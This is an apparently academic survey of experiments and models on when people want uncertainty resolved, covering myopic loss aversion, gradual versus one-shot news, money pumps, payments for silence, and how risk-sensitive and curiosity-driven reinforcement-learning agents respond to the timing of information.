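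The usual explanation is *myopic loss aversion*, in which a loss-averse person judges each result separately as it arrives. Haigh and List (2002) illustrate this in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* If a loss hurts $\lambda$ times as much as an equal gain pleases, a stake of 1 in a single round is worth $(2.5-2\lambda)/3$, which is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 1.25. Three rounds judged together are worth $(37.5-24\lambda)/27$, which is positive if $\lambda$ is below 1.56. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 1.4 would refuse the bet one round at a time but accept it in blocks of three.

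Haigh and List expected professionals to be less prone to this. They recruited 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, who could bet up to 4 dollars a round, and 64 students, who could bet up to 1 dollar. But the traders responded more strongly than the students.

In both experiments, however, the group that saw fewer results also had fewer chances to change its bet. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004), in *Myopic Loss Aversion*, separated the two. They gave 135 students at Tilburg University up to 70 cents a round and added a third group, which fixed its bet for three rounds but saw each result as it came. The table shows the average percentage bet in each experiment:

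| Participants | Bet and see results every round | Bet every three rounds, see results every round | Bet and see results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and Potters, students | 50.5 | – | 67.4 |
| Haigh and List, students | 50.9 | – | 62.5 |
| Haigh and List, traders | 45 | – | 75 |
| Bellemare and colleagues, students | 59.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

In Bellemare and colleagues' experiment, the third group bet about as much as the group that could change its bet every round, so the researchers concluded that information alone caused the effect. Dillenberger cites this result in support of the gradual resolution premium. But the evidence was already divided. Thomas Langer and Martin Weber had run a similar comparison in which participants reinvested their winnings, and found that seeing results more often made no difference if the bets were fixed.

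Later work mostly supports Langer and Weber. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* found that the freedom to change a bet matters at least as much as feedback, and *An experimental analysis of myopic loss aversion* (2014) found that feedback contributes only marginally.

The largest tests come from *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024). It repeated the original comparison, in which feedback and flexibility change together, with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. An earlier study had found no effect when returns were realistic, but this one found an effect in every condition tested, including gains of 25 percent and losses of 10 percent, compound returns and longer horizons. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2025) varied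 feedback and flexibility separately in two large studies and reports that the effect comes mainly from how often people can revise their investments.

A fund manager who replaces monthly statements with yearly ones should therefore not count on clients taking more risk. The manager may have to limit how often clients can trade, which restricts what they can do and not just what they learn. Defaults may help, because participants in *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* seldom switched from the horizon they started with, whether long or short, although those who did switch more often moved to the short one.

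### Wanting to know sooner

Bets reveal attitudes to information only indirectly. When researchers ask people when they want to know, most usually choose sooner. Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann found this in *Attention and Dread*, but later information became more attractive when people could turn their attention away from the unpleasant event, an electric shock. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024) report in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* that people facing a possible shock preferred to learn everything at once.

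A sender may also be able to affect how much people want to know. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman and colleagues report five experiments with 2,361 participants. People were keener to get information they couldn't use when the question seemed important, when it had come up recently, and when they expected good news.

The wording of the choice can reverse whether people prefer early or late resolution. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) offered people the same kinds of staged uncertainty in two versions. In the lottery version, chance decided the outcome during the experiment. In the information version, chance had already decided it and participants chose when to find out. People preferred later resolution in the lottery version and earlier resolution in the information version, and they paid for their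 preferred timing in both. She found no aversion to gradual resolution in either version.

In the Saturday prize example, the organiser would toss the coin on Wednesday or Friday for the lottery version. For the information version, the organiser would toss it on Monday, cover it, and lift the cover on Wednesday or Friday. The agent's belief path is the same in both versions, so no model based only on that path can explain the reversal.

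People don't always want to wait for a lottery's result, though. In a 2015 experiment by Zimmermann, participants won if three dice added up to more than a threshold. Given a choice of when to throw the dice, 45 percent wanted to throw all three on the first day, 24 percent all three on the third day, and 31 percent one each day.

### Conclusive good news or conclusive bad news

Partial news is *positively skewed* when good news is rare but conclusive and bad news is common but leaves some hope. With an even chance of the Saturday prize, the plan that gives bad news in steps (moving the belief to 1 or 1/4) is positively skewed, and the plan that gives good news in steps (moving it to 0 or 3/4) is negatively skewed.

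Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023) found in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* that participants strongly preferred positively skewed information, both in the laboratory and in field studies where the news concerned their decisions or their view of themselves. Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis of the three laboratory and two field experiments in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, tried other statistical tests, and reached the same conclusions.

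Without loss aversion, Duraj and He's agent would make the opposite choice, because it prefers to get good news in steps and bad news all at once.

The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* reports that almost all participants who turned down highly accurate sources also turned down negatively skewed ones, but a substantial proportion accepted positively skewed ones. A sender who wants such people to learn something could therefore start with a test that sometimes proves they are well and never proves they are ill. Lipnowski and Mathevet's plan for the patient who wants only good news has this form, since only its all-clear is conclusive.

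### Three boxes and four choices

Gul and colleagues asked 125 students at the University of Maryland to pick one of three boxes on a screen. Either one or two of the boxes contained $10. In two of the four problems, the boxes opened one at a time, a minute apart, and a student could have her own box opened first or last. She learned the result at once if it opened first, and gradually from the other two boxes if it opened last. In the other two problems, all the boxes opened together, either at the start or at the end of a two-minute wait.

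| How the boxes open | Boxes with a prize | Chance of winning if she chooses late | Chose early |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | Rises from 1/3 to 1/2, or falls to 0 | 39% |
| One at a time | 2 | Rises from 2/3 to 1, or falls to 1/2 | 59% |
| All together | 1 | Stays at 1/3 until the end | 66% |
| All together | 2 | Stays at 2/3 until the end | 65% |

The percentages leave out students who would have switched for one cent, who made up between 16 and 25 percent in each problem. About a third would not switch even for 50 cents, the highest amount offered.

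The majority chose to learn gradually in only one problem, where good news came in steps and bad news came all at once. Gul and colleagues compare this pattern of news to "up or out" employment policies, under which a firm regularly either gives people a small promotion or dismisses them.

Kreps-Porteus preferences, a preference for one-shot resolution, and a taste for suspense or surprise can't explain why someone would choose differently in the two problems where the boxes open one at a time. For a Kreps-Porteus agent who values winning at 1 and losing at 0, learning early is worth 1/3 with one prize, and learning gradually is worth $\tfrac23\Phi(\tfrac12)$. With two prizes, the values are 2/3 and $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\Phi(\tfrac12)$. Learning early is better in each problem exactly when $\Phi(\tfrac12)$ is below 1/2, so the agent must make the same choice in both.

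An agent with a preference for one-shot resolution would never choose to learn gradually, and wouldn't care about timing when all the boxes open together. The one-prize and two-prize problems are mirror images with equally large changes in belief, so an audience that enjoys suspense or surprise must also choose the same way in both.

Many individuals did behave as these models require. Adding up the choices Gul and colleagues list shows that about half the students chose the same way in both one-at-a-time problems, and another 16 percent were indifferent in all four problems. The models fail because about 21 percent chose late with one prize and early with two, while only about 6 percent did the reverse.

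News utility does better on this pair of problems. With the square-root function and no loss aversion, the one-prize problem gives the agent a news utility of 0.08 if it learns gradually and −0.11 if it learns at once. With two prizes the signs reverse, so the agent prefers to learn at once. But when the boxes all open together, this agent has no reason to prefer early opening to late, while most students preferred early. Its preferences also don't match those of Masatlioglu and colleagues' participants.

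The two experiments don't directly contradict each other. Masatlioglu and colleagues started everyone at an even chance and compared the two directions of skew, while Gul and colleagues used starting chances of 1/3 and 2/3 and compared partial news with immediate full disclosure.

### Peaks and troughs

Gul and colleagues explain the choices with a model that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer published in 2021. The agent's chances at each date form an *evolving lottery*, and a disclosure plan is a gamble over these paths. The agent values a whole path by its average and by its best and worst moments. When there is one prize to win or lose and $p_t$ is the chance of winning at date $t$, a path over $N$ dates is worth

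$$\frac{1-\theta_h-\theta_\ell}{N}\sum_t v(p_t)\;+\;\theta_h \max_t v(p_t)\;+\;\theta_\ell \min_t v(p_t)$$

The curvature of $v$ determines the agent's preference for early or late news, as the curvature of $\Phi$ does for the Kreps-Porteus agent. The weight $\theta_h$ applies to the peak of the path and $\theta_\ell$ to its trough. If both weights are zero and $v$ is a straight line, the agent doesn't care how it finds out.

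In the one-prize problem, which has three equally likely cases, a student who learns at once has a believed chance of winning that peaks at 1 if she wins and at 1/3 in the two cases where she loses. If she waits, the peak in one of the losing cases is 1/2 instead. The troughs are the same either way, so with a linear $v$ waiting is worth $\theta_h/18$ more. A student who enjoys getting her hopes up, even if she then loses, will wait.

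With two prizes, waiting leaves the peaks unchanged but lowers the trough on one of the winning paths from 2/3 to 1/2, because the chance of winning now drops before the win. Waiting therefore changes the value by $-\theta_\ell/18$. A convex $v$ and a large enough positive $\theta_h$ together produce the majority's choice in all four problems.

With a straight $v$ and a $\theta_h$ of 0.2, the pleasure of a false hope makes waiting worth about 11 cents on a 10-dollar prize. An agent would need a much larger $\theta_h$ or a curved $v$ to refuse 50 cents to switch. The model can also fit preferences over skewness poorly. With a straight $v$ and no weight on troughs, an agent that values peaks prefers the negatively skewed plan for the Saturday prize, because that plan's average peak is 0.79, compared with 0.75 for its mirror image.

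The students' preferences varied widely. Of those who weren't indifferent in every problem, Gul and colleagues classify 29 percent as thrill seekers. These students never strictly preferred late news when the boxes opened together, but they did when one prize made gradual good news possible. Another 22 percent wanted early news in every problem, 13 percent wanted late news in every problem, and 8 percent avoided gradual news but wanted to wait in at least one problem where the boxes opened together.

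### Amounts of money and chances of winning

Lee and colleagues found that the choice also depends on what is uncertain. They showed 200 people sets of three cards, and a computer removed two cards from each set at random. In some sets, the remaining card gave a payment, such as 40, 60 or 80 credits, with 8 credits to the dollar. In others, it gave the percentage chance of winning 100 credits. Participants could have the two cards removed at once or 15 seconds apart.

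Across 16 sets of each kind, people chose the gradual method 76 percent of the time for payments but 44 percent of the time for chances. About 43 percent of participants usually chose the gradual method for payments and the all-at-once method for chances. A Kreps-Porteus agent with a convex $\Phi$ would choose all at once for both, and one with a concave $\Phi$ would choose gradual for both.

Recent bad news changed how participants wanted to learn the outcome. Lee and colleagues gave 102 of the participants four cards and removed one before asking them to choose. When the cards showed payments, participants chose to learn gradually 86 percent of the time after the lowest card was removed, but only 42 percent of the time after the highest was removed. When the cards showed chances, the figures were 56 and 40 percent, which are not significantly different.

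Framing the same outcomes as losses also made gradual resolution less popular. In a separate experiment, 82 people started with 100 credits, or a guaranteed win of 100 credits, and the cards showed how much they would lose. The share of gradual choices fell by about 21 percentage points for payments and 6 points for chances, though most choices for payments were still gradual.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people choose between lotteries and pay little attention to time. Someone facing cards of 40, 60 and 80 may keep going, hoping the 40 will disappear and leave a more attractive lottery between 60 and 80. In a further experiment with 60 people, those who valued the best two-card lotteries more highly were more likely to choose gradual resolution. People also saw larger differences between lotteries when the cards showed money.

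### The people who dislike compound lotteries

The best laboratory support for Dillenberger's model comes from Yoram Halevy's 2007 study, in which participants stated the lowest price they would accept for each of four lotteries. Dillenberger reports that about 60 percent of participants gave answers consistent with time neutrality and recursivity. About 40 percent of all participants fitted a recursive model without expected utility. On average, this 40 percent asked roughly the same price for the lottery that resolved entirely in the first stage as for the one that resolved entirely in the second, and a lower price for one that resolved over both stages.

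However, Halevy did not explicitly mention timing in the task. Lee and colleagues measured attitudes to compound lotteries and to gradual resolution in the same people and found no significant correlation between the two attitudes. A sender who identified Halevy's 40 percent would therefore not necessarily have found the people who dislike hearing news in instalments.

### What a sender can count on

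A sender who follows Dillenberger and uses gradual disclosure to get people to turn down a gamble over sums of money, as on Lee and colleagues' cards, will probably make the gamble more attractive to most of them. An organiser who saw that students liked gradual disclosure with one prize would make a similar mistake by using it with two. Even a plan with the right dates can fail if its wording suggests that the outcome is already settled when people would rather wait for a draw, or the reverse.

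The stakes in these experiments also limit what a sender can infer. For the students who refused 50 cents to switch, finding out the way they preferred was worth at least 15 percent of their average winnings when there was one prize and 7.5 percent when there were two. Most of the others would have switched for less, so a sender could change their decision only if the alternative was almost as good. The waits lasted from seconds to a few days, and people waiting months for something important could have stronger, weaker or opposite preferences.

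A sender who wants to make an option attractive could let each person choose the disclosure plan instead of guessing which one they prefer. In the one-prize problem, that would suit both the 61 percent who wanted to wait and the 39 percent who didn't. A sender who wants to make an option unattractive would have to know each person's tastes in advance, because people given the choice would pick the plan they disliked least.

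## How an agent can protect itself, and whether steering it is exploitation

Whoever controls the information may charge people to choose how they find out. Philosophers and economists often test preferences by asking whether a trader could exploit an agent that has them. The usual test is a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free by refusing them all. An agent that values a staged gamble by working backwards from the last stage escapes the best-known pump used against preferences that depart from expected utility, but it will still pay a lot to change when it learns the outcome.

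### The pump that this agent escapes

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin on Wednesday. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, the agent gets a ticket with an even chance of 100 dollars, to be drawn on Friday, and may swap the ticket for a sure 40. The agent is Gul's, with disappointments counted double, so the ticket alone is worth 33.3 to it. After heads it would therefore swap. Its view on Monday depends on how it values a plan:

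| How the agent values a plan on Monday | Swap after heads | Keep the ticket after heads |
|---|---|---|
| By the final odds | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| Backwards from the last stage | 13.3 | 11.1 |

An agent that goes by the final odds prefers a quarter chance of 100 to a half chance of 40. On Monday it wants to keep the ticket, but on Wednesday it will swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows how a trader can charge for such a reversal. On Monday the trader offers, for 50 cents, to replace the arrangement with one that is the same except that the agent has no right to swap. The agent foresees that it will otherwise swap, so it pays, and values what it now has at 13.8. It could have had the same gamble without paying by refusing both this offer and the later swap.

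An agent that works backwards treats the ticket as worth 33.3 before it considers the coin. Swapping then looks better on Monday as well as on Wednesday. The agent's preferences are *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes, so the trader can't charge it for changing its mind.

However, this agent values a one-in-four chance of getting 100 at 14.3 if it hears the result all at once, and at 11.1 if it hears about the coin on Wednesday and the ticket on Friday. It would pay up to 3.2 to hear about both together.

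### Charging for silence

The ten-rung ladder makes that payment much larger. It cuts the value of an even chance of 100 dollars from 33.3 to 3.0, so a sender who could send either every message or only the result can charge the agent up to about 30 dollars to send only the result. The payment doesn't change the agent's chance of winning or the size of the prize.

To collect the money, the sender must convince the agent that the messages will come if it refuses to pay, even though sending them then may gain the sender nothing. The agent must also believe that the messages will stop if it pays. If the sender can renew the threat, an agent that trusts each new promise will pay each time, because it can't recover its earlier payments. After four payments of 30 dollars, it will have spent 120 dollars on a gamble that can't pay more than 100. An agent that expects the threat to return has no reason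 to pay even once, so a sender facing an agent with foresight must be able to commit to staying silent once paid.

*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a money pump that works against agents with cyclical preferences even if they have foresight, provided the exploiter is persistent. The paper questions whether an exploitable agent must be irrational.

### A purchase or a loss

Paying 30 dollars for silence looks reasonable if the agent values the silence itself. A week without alarming messages may be worth money, just as a quiet hotel room is. But if only the prize matters, the agent gets nothing for its money.

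These readings differ on what counts as an outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. If an agent can reasonably care how it finds out, winning after twenty-five messages is a different outcome from winning after one, and silence has real value. Otherwise, the messages are irrelevant and the payment is wasted.

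The case for calling silence a good is strongest when the messages the agent pays to avoid will hurt it. The agent pays before the disappointments arrive, so it isn't trying to recover a past loss. The case is weaker for an agent that feels nothing and only follows a formula that doubles some weights. Dillenberger's axioms describe both agents equally well because they only concern choices.

Suppose the agent pays a sender 25 dollars for silence. Whether this helps the agent depends on what would have happened without the sender:

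| Without the sender | Value to the agent without the sender | Value after paying 25 | Average money, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive rung by rung | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50, then 25 |
| Only the result arrives | 33.3 | 8.3 | 50, then 25 |

In the first row, the sender resembles a firm that sells an email filter, and the agent is better off by its own standards. In the second, the sender creates the threat it is paid to remove, and the agent is much worse off. The agent loses 25 dollars to each sender, so the two look the same if we count only money. If we also count the agent's preferences, we can tell them apart and object to the second sender without calling the agent irrational.

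The second row shows extortion, which isn't strictly a money pump either. If the agent turns down the offer, it gets the messages, so it could not have kept the silent gamble for free. Expected-utility maximisers can be extorted too. One that cares only about average winnings would pay up to 50 dollars to stop someone burning its ticket. But burning the ticket would take away its chance of winning, whereas the sender only has to threaten the agent that dislikes instalments with accurate messages, which may be cheap and legal to send.

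The same comparison applies when neither side pays the other. If a sender uses the ladder to make the agent settle for a sure 4 dollars, and the agent would otherwise have heard only the result, it loses 29.3 by its own valuation and 46 in average winnings.

A sender can use information to money-pump some agents in the strict sense. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, study agents that care whether the odds of a bet are known. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and an agent would rather bet that a fair coin lands heads than that a ball drawn from the urn is red. It would also rather bet on tails than on black. A sender offers to reveal whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

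Suppose a report will tell the agent whether the coin and the colour match. If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket pay in the same cases. If they don't, one ticket wins and the other loses, and an agent with no favourite side or colour is indifferent between them. Either report therefore removes the agent's preference for the coin, and if the heads ticket carries a small charge, the agent will then swap it for the red one. Because the agent foresees this swap, it pays a second small charge not to hear the report, although it could have kept the heads ticket by refusing every trade.

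This agent pays to control its own later choice, whereas the agent on the ladder has no later choice. Elga and Gustafsson conclude that if vulnerability to money pumps is irrational, so is sensitivity to ambiguity. They acknowledge that a full argument would have to answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

### Refusing to look

An agent that dislikes receiving information in instalments can ignore every message until the last. It loses nothing by waiting if the full answer arrives before it has to decide, but it can lose a lot if only a partial report will arrive in time and it ignores that report.

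Suppose the agent must choose on Wednesday between an even chance of winning 100 and a sure amount. It can first see a report that moves its probability of winning to 3/4 or 1/4. If it chooses the gamble, it learns the result on Friday.

| Sure amount | Value if it refuses the report | Value if it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 15 | 33.3 | 30.0 |

The report is useful when the sure amount is 40, because the agent can use it to decide when to gamble, but when the sure amount is 15 the agent would do better not to know. If the agent never looked, it would lose 6.7 at 40 and save only 3.3 at 15, so it has to judge each report by what it could do with the information.

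To refuse information, an agent must also control what reaches it. A patient can decline a test, but an investor may see the price on every screen in the office.

Some people can receive information and still protect themselves by choosing what to believe in response. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, model a person as two selves. The first receives a signal, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses a belief for the second, who takes that belief at face value and acts on it. Both selves get the same payoff, which may depend directly on the chosen belief. If the first self can choose any belief, more information never makes the person worse off, whatever decision they face.

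Limits on self-deception can reverse this. Suppose someone has no decision to make and enjoys being unsure, with welfare $\nu(1-\nu)$ at belief $\nu$. At an even prior, her welfare is 0.25. A conclusive test reduces it to 0 if she believes what the evidence implies. If she can instead believe anything the evidence hasn't ruled out, she can keep believing one half after an imperfect test, but a conclusive test still reduces her welfare to 0.

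Deimen and Rivera Mora prove that more information is safe in every decision problem if and only if the set of beliefs open to the person never shrinks when the evidence rules out more states. Neither someone who updates strictly by Bayes' rule nor someone who merely respects proof meets this condition. But more information can't hurt the latter if every signal is possible in every state, because then no signal proves anything.

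The defence can do harm, because the second self acts on the chosen belief. A patient who persuades herself that she is well may put off treatment. The theorem that more information doesn't make an agent worse off takes this into account, but it doesn't imply that her health will improve. The model also has only one round of learning before the action, so it doesn't cover an agent that dislikes a long series of messages.

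### Filtering and batching

A filter can deliver messages in groups without discarding any of them. For Gul's agent, even small groups help, provided that it treats each delivery as a single stage:

| What the agent sees | Value with four rungs | Value with ten rungs |
|---|---|---|
| Each message as it comes | 20.0 | 3.0 |
| Messages in pairs | 33.3 | 14.0 |
| Only the final result | 33.3 | 33.3 |

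On the four-rung ladder, each pair of messages either settles the matter or returns the agent to the middle. The agent never stops at a disappointing halfway point, so pairing removes the whole gradual resolution premium. On the ten-rung ladder, a pair can still leave the agent lower than it started, so removing the whole premium requires longer delays.

The delay is the main drawback, because the agent can't act on a message that its filter is holding. The filter must also hide whether anything has arrived. The job applicant's email filter protected her because her inbox looked the same on Monday whether or not she had an offer. If she could have seen that the filter was empty, she would have learned that she had no offer.

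An agent that enjoys getting good news in steps would lose that pleasure if it batched all its information. Whoever filters the information controls what the agent sees and when, so an agent that delegates the filtering has a second sender who could steer it.

### Choosing one's own information in advance

An agent can also be its own sender. Liu (2022), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, studies a saver who knows she will be tempted to spend too much when her money arrives. She can't lock the money away, but she can choose beforehand what she will know about the return on savings, such as by picking a news channel or a financial adviser.

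Suppose one dollar saved will return 1.55 with probability 0.3 and 1.05 otherwise, and that her utility is linear in consumption. Today she values consumption at both future dates equally, so she wants to save whichever return occurs. When the money arrives, she will value later consumption at only 80 percent of present consumption, so she will save only if the expected return is at least 1.25, which means she must believe the probability of the high return is at least 0.4.

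| What she arranges to learn | How often she saves | Her payoff, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 1.000 |
| The exact return | 30% of the time | 1.165 |
| A forecast that is sometimes too hopeful | 75% of the time | 1.188 |

The best forecast is always "high" when the return is high, and is also "high" 64 percent of the time when the return is low. This is the prosecutor's plan from the courtroom example, except that the saver is persuading herself. If saving at the low return were a mistake even by her present standards, she would do best to learn the exact return.

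Liu finds that this defence has a narrow range. In a standard family of utility functions, full information is always best once relative risk aversion reaches one minus the weight on later consumption. That threshold is only 0.2 here, far below the values of 3 to 10 in the finance models discussed earlier. In this family, the same parameter also determines how willing the saver is to shift consumption between dates. When Liu separates the two and makes her perfectly willing to shift consumption, risk aversion no longer changes which form of information is best.

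The plan also assumes that the later self can't learn more or forget. In the example, the later self would gain from looking up the exact return, and would then save only 30 percent of the time. So the saver needs to make the facts hard to find when the later self chooses, which may be no easier than locking away the money.

Jakobsen (2021), in *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion*, shows that a person's full set of rankings over information sources can reveal the tastes and prior beliefs of both her earlier and later selves. A sender who could observe enough of her filters and subscriptions might therefore learn how to steer her.

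### Accepting reduction, and binding oneself to a plan

An agent that accepts reduction judges every staged gamble by its final odds, so it gives up nothing to avoid news along the way. But if it is still averse to disappointment, it becomes the agent in the first table that wanted to keep the ticket on Monday and swapped it on Wednesday.

The certainty effect causes the reversal, because the 40 becomes certain only after the coin lands heads. An agent that considers only what can still happen will then revalue the ticket and change its mind.

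A sender can use this without charging anything. If the agent has to choose between the 40 and the ticket before it hears about the coin, it keeps the ticket. If the sender announces heads first, it takes the 40. Yet the agent learns nothing from the announcement about the ticket's chance of winning, and the choice matters only if the coin lands heads. Accepting reduction protects the agent from piecemeal reports, but a sender can still steer it by controlling whether news comes before or after a choice. The agent that works backwards would take the 40 either way.

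*Consistent dynamic choice and non-expected utility preferences* studies this conflict in two leading models of choice with unknown odds. If an agent accepts reduction and considers only the consequences it can still reach, both models become expected utility. The paper discusses weakening reduction as one remedy.

An agent can also protect itself by letting past possibilities affect its current choices. *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (Segal 1997) shows that an agent can accept reduction, stick to its plans and still depart from expected utility if it has a separate set of preferences for each point in the decision tree. In the coin example, such an agent would keep the ticket after heads because it had just risked tails. If it were offered the same ticket or a sure 40 without a coin toss first, it would take the 40.

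Philosophers who defend *resolute choice* want the agent to follow its plan even when it would choose differently if it reconsidered. Elga and Gustafsson name Lara Buchak, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen among those who have used this idea to answer exploitation arguments. A resolute agent would refuse both the trader's 50-cent offer on Monday and the swap on Wednesday.

Gustafsson objects that an agent with a plan must still choose on Wednesday. If it prefers the 40, sticking to the plan means acting against its preference. If it now prefers the ticket because it once planned to keep it, it cares about a past decision whose reasons no longer apply. An outside constraint, such as a contract, would hold it to the plan, but that is an extra option that someone can charge for. In the coin example, the trader was selling such a constraint for 50 cents.

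The agent can avoid reversals, contracts and payments for silence by maximising expected utility. If its utility is linear in money, it would then keep the ticket both before and after the toss, because an average of 50 is more than 40. But this changes which gambles it accepts as well as how it responds to news. An agent that refused the ticket because it hated disappointment could no longer refuse it for that reason.

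## Artificial agents whose objectives make timing matter

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers assign to what it achieves. The standard objective is to maximise the expected total reward. If the reward depends only on the state of the world and the agent's actions, an agent with this objective behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. It values a 3/4 chance of a reward of 1 at 0.75, and early reports about the outcome don't change that value unless the agent can act on them.

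Designers often change this objective to make an agent more cautious or more willing to explore. Some of these changes also give the agent preferences about how its uncertainty resolves, whether or not the designers meant them to.

### Caution applied at every step

One way to make an agent cautious is to have it judge a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes. This measure is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. If the agent looks only at the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, a chance $p$ of a reward of 1 is worth

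$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\Big\{0,\ 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$ and a 3/4 chance of winning, losses make up a quarter of all outcomes and therefore half of the worst half, so the gamble is worth 0.5.

A *nested* risk measure applies this rule again at every time step, working backwards from the end:

$$V_t = r_t + \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,V_{t+1}\mid \text{what the agent knows at } t\,\big]$$

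Suppose a sender adds a signal that moves the agent's belief to 1/2 or 1 with equal chance, one step before the result. At a belief of 1/2, the worst half of outcomes contains only losses, so the gamble is worth 0. At a belief of 1, it is worth 1. Before the signal, the agent faces an even chance of 0 or 1, and the worst half of that is 0, so it values the gamble at 0. It will therefore choose a sure 0.3 if it will get this signal, even though it would choose the gamble if it heard everything at once.

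An extra signal can also make a gamble more attractive. An even chance of winning is worth 0 to this agent if it learns the result in one step. Suppose instead that good news comes in steps, so that the agent's belief that it will win first moves to 0 with probability 1/3 or to 3/4 with probability 2/3. The gamble is then worth 1/6, and the agent would choose it over a sure 0.1. This is consistent with Dillenberger's result that, among agents with rank-dependent utility, a family that includes CVaR, only expected-utility maximizers prefer one-shot resolution in every case.

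*RA-PbRL* (2024) gives an example of two policies (rules for choosing actions) that produce the same distribution of rewards. Both score 0.41 when CVaR is applied once to the total reward, but under nested CVaR one scores 0.33 and the other 0.36.

A sender can use this weakness only if it controls what the agent observes at each step and the agent takes the reports into account when it plans. A designer can limit the sender's influence by batching reports within fixed time steps.

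### Why designers accept the cost

An alternative is to apply CVaR once, to the distribution of total reward from the present onwards. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows how an agent that does this at every decision abandons its own plans. The agent in the paper judges its options by the worst tenth of outcomes. It can enter a gamble that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, the gamble instead leads to a choice between a certain 0 and a second gamble, which gives −2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9.

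At the start, the outcomes of the second choice are exactly the worst tenth of all outcomes. Taking the risk there gives an average of 0.7, which is better than the sure 0, so the agent plans to take the risk. But if it reaches the second choice, the worst tenth of the risk's outcomes is −2, so it takes the sure 0.

A nested measure prevents such reversals, as working backwards did in the earlier example of the coin and the ticket. It also simplifies computation. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best action then depends only on the current state, whereas an agent that applies CVaR once to the total must track extra information.

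A nested agent can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that the second choice can lead, through a chain of one-in-ten chances, to a loss of 5. The probability of that loss is 1 in 1,000 at the second choice and 1 in 10,000 at the start. Because the agent judges every stage by the worst tenth of outcomes, it treats the loss as certain and accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it. If a sender combined the reports that follow the second choice into one, the agent would value the gamble at −0.05 and take it.

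A designer can keep consistent plans and remove the timing preference, but only with a particular kind of caution. A theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer states that, under mild conditions, a time-consistent risk measure that depends only on the final odds must be *entropic*. For rewards, this means that the agent values a gamble $X$ at

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma X}\big]$$

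or at one of the limits of this formula, which are the plain average and the worst case. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that the theorem already holds with two periods.

With $\gamma$ at about 2.2, the entropic agent values the 3/4 chance at 0.5, as the CVaR agent does, but it still values it at 0.5 when the extra signal arrives. It therefore chooses the gamble over a sure 0.3 with or without the signal. The formula is the certainty equivalent of an expected-utility maximiser with exponential utility, so the designer has removed the weakness by returning to expected utility.

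Gagne and Dayan also describe an agent that judges risk once, at the start, and then adjusts $\alpha$ as events unfold so that it sticks to its plan. In their first example, $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice. This agent's initial valuation depends only on the odds of the final outcomes. However, it must keep track of the adjusted $\alpha$, and it may take risks that it would refuse if it had started there.

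### Curiosity and the noisy TV

An agent searching a maze for one distant goal gets no reward until it happens to reach it. Designers therefore often add a bonus for exploring, so that the total reward is $r^e + \beta r^i$, where $r^e$ is the task reward, $r^i$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is its weight. A common bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next:

$$r^i_t = \big\lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

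Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, $\phi$ summarises the next image, and $f$ is the agent's prediction of that summary. Familiar places stop giving reward once the agent can predict them, so it moves on. But a screen showing random images can keep giving reward forever, because the images never become predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether a randomly changing TV would distract a curious agent. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal in a nine-room virtual maze. It never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned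 to reach the goal consistently given enough time.

In the same year, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, placed a TV in the corner of the agent's view in randomly generated mazes. They tried five versions, which showed either animal pictures or visual noise. In four of them the picture changed only when the agent used a special action. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. The table shows average scores in the mazes where goals were hardest to find:

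| Bonus | No TV | With a TV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.1 to 8.7 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| Reachability, trained beforehand | 24.7 | 7.4 to 13.8 |
| Reachability, trained during the task | 40.5 | 12.5 to 26.0 |

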